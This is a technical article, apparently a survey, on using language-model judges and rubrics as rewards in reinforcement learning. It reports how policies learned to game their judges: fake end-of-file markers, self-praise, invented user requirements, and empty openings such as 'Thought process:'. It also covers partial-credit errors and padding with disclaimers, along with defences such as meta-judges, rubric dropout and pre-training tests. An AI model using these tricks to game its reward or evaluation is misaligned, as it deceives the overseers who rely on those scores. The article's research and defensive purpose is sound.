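The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not match its results, so the trick doesn't always transfer from one judge to another.

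Comparing pairs of answers did not help either. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that chose between two answers, and rewarded each rollout by the share of other rollouts it beat. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its answers contained fake end-of-file markers and self-praise. The policy also added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the rival answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

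The reasoning judges did not stop reward hacking. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned tricks that got low scores from the gold-standard judge, while the policy trained with a reasoning judge learned one that got high scores. The second result is arguably worse for a developer, because the high gold scores make the training look successful. Some of the slow early rise in those scores may have been real improvement, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

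### Why agreement was a poor guide

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the reasoning judges and how much the judges wrote before scoring. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard and the results of training a model with that judge. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 answers using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and multiplied it by 100, so perfect agreement is 100.

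| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Poor, with clear hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Poor, with clear hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
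| 8B, reasoning, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Very high |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Very high |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table did not prevent hacking. Three other judges had almost the same agreement with the gold standard, about 86, but one led to obvious hacking, one to moderately good gold scores and one to very high gold scores. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the agreement figures alone. Among judges of the same design, higher agreement did go with higher gold scores, as the three levels of reasoning effort show. But agreement was not a useful guide for choosing between designs, which is when a developer most needs one.

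Without distillation, the reasoning judges led to the same kind of hacking as the non-reasoning ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge may need supervision of its reasoning as well as its final scores. But a judge that learns to reason like the gold standard probably learns its blind spots too, so distillation may have seemed to help only because policies that fooled the judge also fooled the gold standard. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because its main measure of quality was the gold standard itself.

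Distillation and reasoning weren't always enough to keep gold scores from declining. Policies trained with a distilled reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters reached a higher peak than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but their scores still fell. When the judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B model, which reasoned but had no special training as a judge, rewards rose quickly but the gold score improved little.

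A fixed test set also lacks the unusual answers that a policy learns to write during training. Testing a judge beforehand on trivial inputs known to fool other judges is an easy way to look for some of the weaknesses a policy might exploit.

A judge can agree well with trusted labels and still give GRPO little to learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an accurate 8-billion-parameter judge that gave nearly the same reward to every rollout in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge separated the rollouts better and trained the best policy. This evidence is thin, with only eight groups of four rollouts and a final test on 100 prompts, but the problem is easy to check for. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes counting the pairs of rollouts in a group that receive identical rewards, and the groups in which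 every rollout receives the same reward. A low count doesn't show that a judge is useful, because a judge that scored at random would also rarely produce ties.

The safest way to choose a judge, though expensive, is to train a small policy with each candidate and compare the policies using a check that the judges did not influence. A stronger language model may not be a good enough check. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the policy's answers exposed a failure that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had both missed, so someone should at least read some of the outputs.

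### Gains that an outside check supports

Training with a judge can also produce real improvements. Evidence of these improvements has to come from a source such as known answers, a program that tests the result, or human experts, not from a similar judge.

Checking against known answers can also show that an apparent gain is false. In one run in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of answers the judge accepted on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, but the policy's accuracy, measured with the policy always choosing its most probable next token, did not detectably improve. With weaker judges, accuracy fell, in one case to 2%.

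Even a real rise in accuracy can overstate how much a policy has learned. Two policies in the same study became 13 and 23 percentage points more accurate when they sampled tokens, as they do in training, but their accuracy hardly changed when they always chose the most probable token. They had learned to give their usual answer more consistently, but had not clearly learned to solve new problems. This is still useful to someone who samples a single answer.

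Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiments, among the first, used a better test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 science prompts, then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. A program compared the chosen option with the correct one, and they used GPT-4o only when the program could not find an answer. Policies trained with rubrics beat both the original model and the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The best rubric method also beat training on grades alone by up to 7%.

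That 7% is a relative gain, so a policy scoring 35% would rise by about two and a half points. The same method's relative gain on HealthBench was as high as 31%. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so they are a partly independent standard, but the training judge also applied them. The smaller GPQA gain is therefore better evidence that the policy learned something, but its error bars come from testing each trained policy ten times, not from repeating the training.

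In some cases a judge's reward has worked better than a mechanical one. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on a computer, such as changing settings in a browser, using rewards from either a judge or scripts that check whether the task succeeded. Agents trained with the judge had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher on the test tasks, a gap of about 2.9 standard errors, but did worse on the training tasks. One plausible reason for the better test results is that the judge gave finer-grained scores, so the agents could learn from attempts that nearly worked. Each type of software had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, however, so the result needs repeating on a larger set.

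*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) used a judge that estimated how likely an answer was to have come from a collection of reference answers. Policies trained with this judge alone matched or beat ones trained with verifiable rewards in arithmetic, coding and chemistry. The paper identifies training the judge alongside the policy as one key to this success. A fixed judge would have kept making the same mistakes, which the policy could have learned to exploit.

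### A judge with its own judge

The most impressive evidence comes from mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a simple program can't check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a judge to find the flaws in a proof and score it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs for training, and the judge's reward depended on how close its score came to theirs.

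This reward had a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the judge could earn full marks by giving it 0 and inventing a flaw that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to read the first one's report and check that the flaws were real and justified the score. The first judge's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures closeness to the experts' score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second judge's rating of the report. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with a worthless explanation earns nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of accuracy in the scores. The second judge measured that quality itself, so these figures alone don't show that the reports improved.

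The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. The training judge gave the proof a score, $R_Y$. The assessment earned $R_Z$, which was high if the policy's score for its own proof matched the judge's and the explanation was sound. The total reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z).$$

A policy that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it admits this and explains the flaw correctly, and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so honesty about a failure is rewarded, but never as much as success. The kind of self-praise that fooled gpt-oss-120b therefore doesn't increase the reward, as long as the judge recognises the bad proof.

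As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the judge on new proofs. To label each proof, they collected many reports from the first judge and had the second check any reported flaws repeatedly. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, it received a score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

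Experts then graded the final system's proofs for several competitions. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. These marks are much stronger evidence than the paper's other comparisons, some of which relied on its own judge.

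The way the system chose its proofs makes the result more convincing. For each problem, it began with 64 attempts, had the judge analyse each one 64 times, and improved the best for up to 16 rounds. Like training, this search favours any incorrect proof that the judge rates highly. If the judge had a serious weakness that the policy could exploit, experts would probably have found errors in the highly rated proofs, but the proofs that passed all 64 checks were correct.

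The competition results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how much the second judge contributed. Proofs also suit this approach unusually well, because nearly everything needed to check a proof is on the page. Judging medical advice requires outside knowledge, and a second judge built from a similar model may make the same factual errors as the first.

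## Grading against a rubric

With a rubric, the judge doesn't have to decide what a good answer should contain. Training can still go wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important.

### From criteria to a reward

Let $w_1, \dots, w_d$ be the weights of the criteria in one prompt's rubric. A positive weight marks something a good answer does, and a negative weight marks something it avoids. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if criterion $k$ is true of the answer and to 0 if it isn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, turns these judgements into the reward

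$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion whose fault it avoids. The reward is the earned weight divided by the total weight, so it stays between 0 and 1.

The table shows an invented rubric for the patient who asked about ibuprofen, applied to two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the short answer? | True of the long answer? |
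|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests an alternative, such as paracetamol | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her to speak to a pharmacist or doctor | +2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach | +2 | No | Yes |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe with any blood pressure tablet | −4 | No | No |

The short answer earns 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 of 16 points, a reward of 0.75, and the long answer earns a reward of 1. Suppose the long answer runs to two pages and also falsely claims that taking ibuprofen with food stops it from raising blood pressure, which could lead her to ignore the warning. No criterion covers this claim, so the answer keeps its full reward even though the judge applied the rubric correctly.

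HealthBench uses a different formula, which subtracts penalties and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. It gives the short answer a score of 8/12, or 0.67. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant and a scale factor. GRPO removes both, so the advantages are the same unless the code clips some of the scores.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues give a milder example from chemistry in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and under the rubric an answer earns nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer gets the same full score whether it adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide or makes an irrelevant remark about calcium carbonate dissolving in acid.

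### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each field, the training judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another. GPT-OSS-120B is the stronger of the two and is the model that accepted the invented platform policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference judge, applying the same rubrics to the same answers.

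Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rates, 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science, are shares of all judgements, not just those on unmet criteria. If the medical answers met about 30% of the criteria, roughly what the untrained model managed, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 15% of the unmet ones, and about 31% of the credit it gave was false.

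To see what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 steps. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous check, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

where the sums run over all the test prompts and their criteria. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

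| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, the panel judged most of the newly credited rubric weight to be undeserved. A larger policy didn't help. In medical runs using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of undeserved credit also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

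The rate can rise because the policy produces more false credit or because it runs out of real improvements, and either would be a reason to stop. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, while the training reward kept climbing. The HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 assigned using physicians' rubrics, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, falling to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

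The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the falling HealthBench score supports the conclusion that the policy trained against it was exploiting real errors.

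### Three errors that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error occurred about equally often. These errors arose naturally, whereas the biases studied in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) were planted in the judge.

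In 36% of cases, the judge treated meeting part of a requirement as meeting all of it. For example, a criterion might require an answer to explain three risks, and the judge might credit an answer that lists three but explains only one. This happened even though the grading instructions told the judge to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

In 35% of cases, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the answer to include a question about where the patient lived. The answer included only a remark that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave credit for the question.

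In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted answers that addressed the criterion's topic without making the required claim. For example, one medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge making this error might accept a general statement that blood volume rises.

GPT-4o-mini gave false credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of error less often. But language models also explained and sorted the errors, and their biases may have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

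Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether judges give credit when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit on a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete the content that met it, leaving the general statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general statements and left the required content, the answers kept 93.1% of their credit from GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% from GPT-5.4-mini. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but the result suggests that these judges often reward an answer for sounding as if it meets the criterion.

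### A signal for when to stop

The exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every answer at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

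$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big].$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability of a token in the answer. The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less probable when the policy can't see the rubric. A gap of −0.2 means a typical token is about 18% less probable. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

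In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, but the training reward did not indicate that training should stop.

The signal improved quality only slightly in these runs. For medical policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, while stopping when the training reward peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The signal might be more useful where quality falls sharply. It can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how close the policy has come to the answers it would give if it could see that rubric.

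When the untrained model could see the rubric, its answers to medical prompts scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice what a model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored without seeing it. The untrained model could simply repeat the criteria, but the result also suggests that much of the difficulty is in guessing which points the rubric's writer wanted.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

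Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel's three models to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. That policy's training reward had closely tracked the panel's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when grading without them.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics.

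| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings told the models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. A patient would probably want the same, but different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

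The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things to an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of the presence weight earned by answers rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the absence weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share earned for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

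Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy may therefore have come to make more false claims mainly because it said more, rather than because each claim was more likely to be false.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. They didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, so they can't tell whether the imbalance caused the decline or was only correlated with it.

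### The trouble with adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a possible cause by changing how the criteria combine. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. On HealthBench, the score under each prompt's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score under criteria that practising clinicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model wrote a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the clinicians' criteria.

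Answer length and a weak KL penalty explained little of the drop in the clinicians' score. Shortening the answers by 42% left the score almost unchanged, and a larger KL penalty restored it only when the policy stopped learning. Requiring groups of the original criteria to be met together for reward, without rewording them, prevented about a third of the drop. Asking the judge for one overall grade based on the full list prevented nearly 40%.

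A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missed decision by earning points for easy extras. Edits to the untrained model's answers showed this. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point.

With grouping, the reward becomes

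$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_j W_j \prod_{i \in j} q_i}{\sum_j W_j},$$

where $W_j$ is the total weight of group $j$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$. One failure therefore costs the answer the whole group. Suppose a group contains three criteria worth three points each, and the policy meets each of the other two half the time, independently. Meeting the third then adds an average of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 points. If the policy meets the others 90% of the time, it adds 7.3. The policy gains most by finishing a nearly complete group, and little by collecting isolated points.

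ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, also gives each group a failure clause, such as one against delaying urgent care. It raised the clinicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the score on the prompts' own criteria. The untrained model scored 54.1, so grouping removes only part of the damage. Large groups could also leave every rollout with zero reward when the policy is weak, and GRPO would then learn nothing from that prompt.

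The same training did less harm outside medicine. In writing, two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained policy almost every time.

### Writing criteria for training

A rubric that works for marking a few finished answers may fail when a policy trains against it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric requires two technical names at least twice each, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a list of at least three anatomical factors. Another criterion requires the answer to be brief. A policy could earn most of these points by learning a template.

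*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) recommends starting with what the user wants. Its rubric writers read several model answers, restate the user's purpose in their own words, and only then write criteria. If they took a request to "improve my Spanish" at face value, they might reward beginner's vocabulary lists even when the context showed that the user was already fluent.

Each criterion should describe something the judge can point to in the answer. Fan and Yoon recommend "asks for the patient's location" over "considers the patient's location", because a passing remark about regions can satisfy the second.

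Splitting a compound criterion into parts helps keep the judge from passing a response that meets only one of them, but it also lets the policy earn points for partial answers. A developer can avoid both problems by having the judge grade each part separately and having the training code give credit only when all the necessary parts are met. A program should check any criterion it can, such as a word limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives such checks priority and shows the judge only the context it needs for each remaining criterion.

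Rubrics also need criteria for what an answer should leave out, including false claims and needless material. These criteria are harder to write, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, and harder to apply, because the judge may not know that a claim is false. For serious faults, a small deduction isn't enough, since the policy can make up the lost points on other criteria. A veto, which sets the whole reward to zero, prevents this, but a badly worded veto will also zero the reward for good answers.

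Access to outside information helps the rubric's writer too. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of fixed grading for training a model to write research reports. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 54.7 before this training. It reached 54.8 with general instructions to the judge, 55.6 with rubrics that a language model wrote from memory, and 56.7 when the rubric writer could first search the web.

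Before training, a developer can try the edits from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* on a sample of answers. If removing the main advice lowers the score by less than adding a keyword raises it, the rubric needs more work. *RubricArmor* (2026) also argues for repairing rubric defects before training, because most existing remedies act during training and leave the rubric unchanged.

### Dropping criteria at random

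Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, keeps the rubric's wording but randomly excludes 30–50% of its criteria from the reward at each training step, always leaving at least three. All the rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

On average, dropout doesn't change which rollouts have an advantage, but it makes an advantage that depends on a single criterion less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. The first is either zero or four, with a standard deviation of two, while the second has a standard deviation of one. Dropout should therefore slow the learning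 of tricks that exploit one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, and tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters.

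| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly reduced the damage from training for too long, so it is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop. If Yang and colleagues had stopped training the science policy without dropout at its best point, around step 200, it would have scored 67.5, about ten points better than the dropout policies' later average.

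The science results are fairly convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three policy sizes. The medical gains are less certain. The largest, three points for a 4-billion-parameter policy, disappeared in a second run with the same settings (23.1, against 23.2 without dropout). Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none in the one setting where it was tested, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important.

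Random dropout also works poorly when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. The result is less clear in the one setting with two runs of each method, where Block Dropout won one pairing and lost the other.

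### Updating the rubric during training

Another approach is to add criteria as the policy's behaviour changes. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria, which they added to human-written rubrics. The policy trained this way had a win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 46.4% for a policy trained on the human rubrics alone. Much of that gain may reflect longer answers, since the length-adjusted win rates were closer, at 30.4% and 28.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where longer answers don't score higher, accuracy was 38.1% compared with 36.2%, a difference of about four questions.

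In *DR Tulu*, Shao and colleagues updated rubrics for research reports in a similar way. A language model read all the rollouts for a prompt and wrote criteria for new strengths and faults, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. To keep the list short, the training code retained the criteria whose scores varied most between rollouts. The updated rubrics raised average scores by up to two points over the original rubrics alone, and the difference grew during training.

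The model that updates the rubric has to recognise reward hacking. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made this easier by comparing the highest-scoring rollout with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the rollout had met a criterion only by exploiting its wording, a judge rewrote the criterion or added a veto. In one case, the user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The judge compared this with the reference answer and added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts.

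The judge's decisions about hacking agreed with human reviewers 99.1% of the time when it had the reference answer and 67.1% when it didn't. Repairing rubrics without a reference lowered the policy's score on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, from 81.2 with unchanged rubrics to 77.4, while repairing them with a reference raised it to 82.9. Replacing the veto with an ordinary weighted criterion lowered that score to 80.8.

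Li and colleagues' full method also sharpened criteria when it found no hacking. The policy trained with this method kept improving against the GPT-4.1 answers over 300 steps, winning 47% of comparisons by the end. A policy trained on fixed rubrics peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against hacking to the fixed rubrics delayed the decline until about step 220. The full method requires a good reference answer for every prompt, which may be hard to obtain for the tasks where developers most need a judge.

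An updated rubric can also drift towards whatever the policy already does. To prevent this, Fan and Yoon revise rubrics only between stages of training. A revision may clarify a criterion but not change what it requires, and they accept it only if it improves agreement with separate reference judgements. Their policies scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than policies trained with an ordinary fixed rubric on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Because these questions have known answers, the scores are stronger evidence than another judge's approval. But the method also changed the criteria's weights, added altered versions of the prompts, and rewarded answers from which a second model could recover key facts. The revisions may therefore account for only part of the gain.

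## Testing a judge before and during training

Revising a rubric helps only if someone notices that the policy is exploiting the judge. Agreement with trusted labels, the usual test of a judge, is a poor predictor of exploitation, so a developer also needs tests for errors that a policy could reuse. The quickest of these take minutes and are done before training, while others run throughout training.

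### Give the judge answers with no content

The first test is to submit answers with no content, such as a single colon, and count how many the judge accepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this test after a failed training run. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked correct.

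Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers on ten existing judges, using questions from five benchmarks. The answers were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings, some in languages other than English. Every judge was given the reference answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures. The table shows some of the results, and those of a judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained to resist such answers.

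| Judge | Empty answers passed, average | Highest rate for one answer on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained as a judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column matters more, because a policy needs only one answer that fools the judge. General-Verifier is fairly safe on average, but it passed "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The rates also depend on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet passed a blank space on 57.7% of problems from the MATH benchmark and on none of the questions in a mixed set of subjects. A developer should therefore run the test on the prompts they plan to use in training.

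Ordinary validation would not have revealed any of this. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did. Its Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o.

Some obvious remedies are unreliable. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B passed from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. A bigger judge isn't necessarily safer either, since the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters passed fewer empty answers than those with 32 and 72 billion. Hiding the question, so that the judge sees only the answer and the reference, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. It still passed 50.1% of empty answers on open-ended reasoning questions, and a judge often needs to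 see such questions to grade the answers.

Newer judges may do better, but researchers have also found more inputs of this kind. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 14 types. The most resistant judge, a small model called xVerify, accepted no type on more than 0.4% of maths problems. Since judges like this exist, a limit of about 1% for any single empty answer seems reasonable. The developer should replace a judge that exceeds this limit, or else retrain it or put a filter in front of it before it provides rewards. *MEMENTO* (2026), a method for working through long documents, added a filter after its policies frequently hacked the judge in early runs. Simple rules and a separate call to a judge screened each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, and flagged answers lost their reward.

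### Estimate which weakness the policy will find

A judge may have several weaknesses, and the worst one on paper isn't always the one that training exploits. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers to get a trick's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts in a training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly passes. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that the policy uses 2% of the time and the judge passes 60% of the time produces about three false rewards per step. A trick that the policy uses 0.1% of the time and the judge passes 95% of the time produces about one every four steps.

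To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems in 36 runs of 300 steps. The policy almost never produced the 14 types of empty answer on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so in most runs they first fine-tuned it on examples containing them, in varying amounts. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

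The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading predictor of which ones policies would exploit. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in one.

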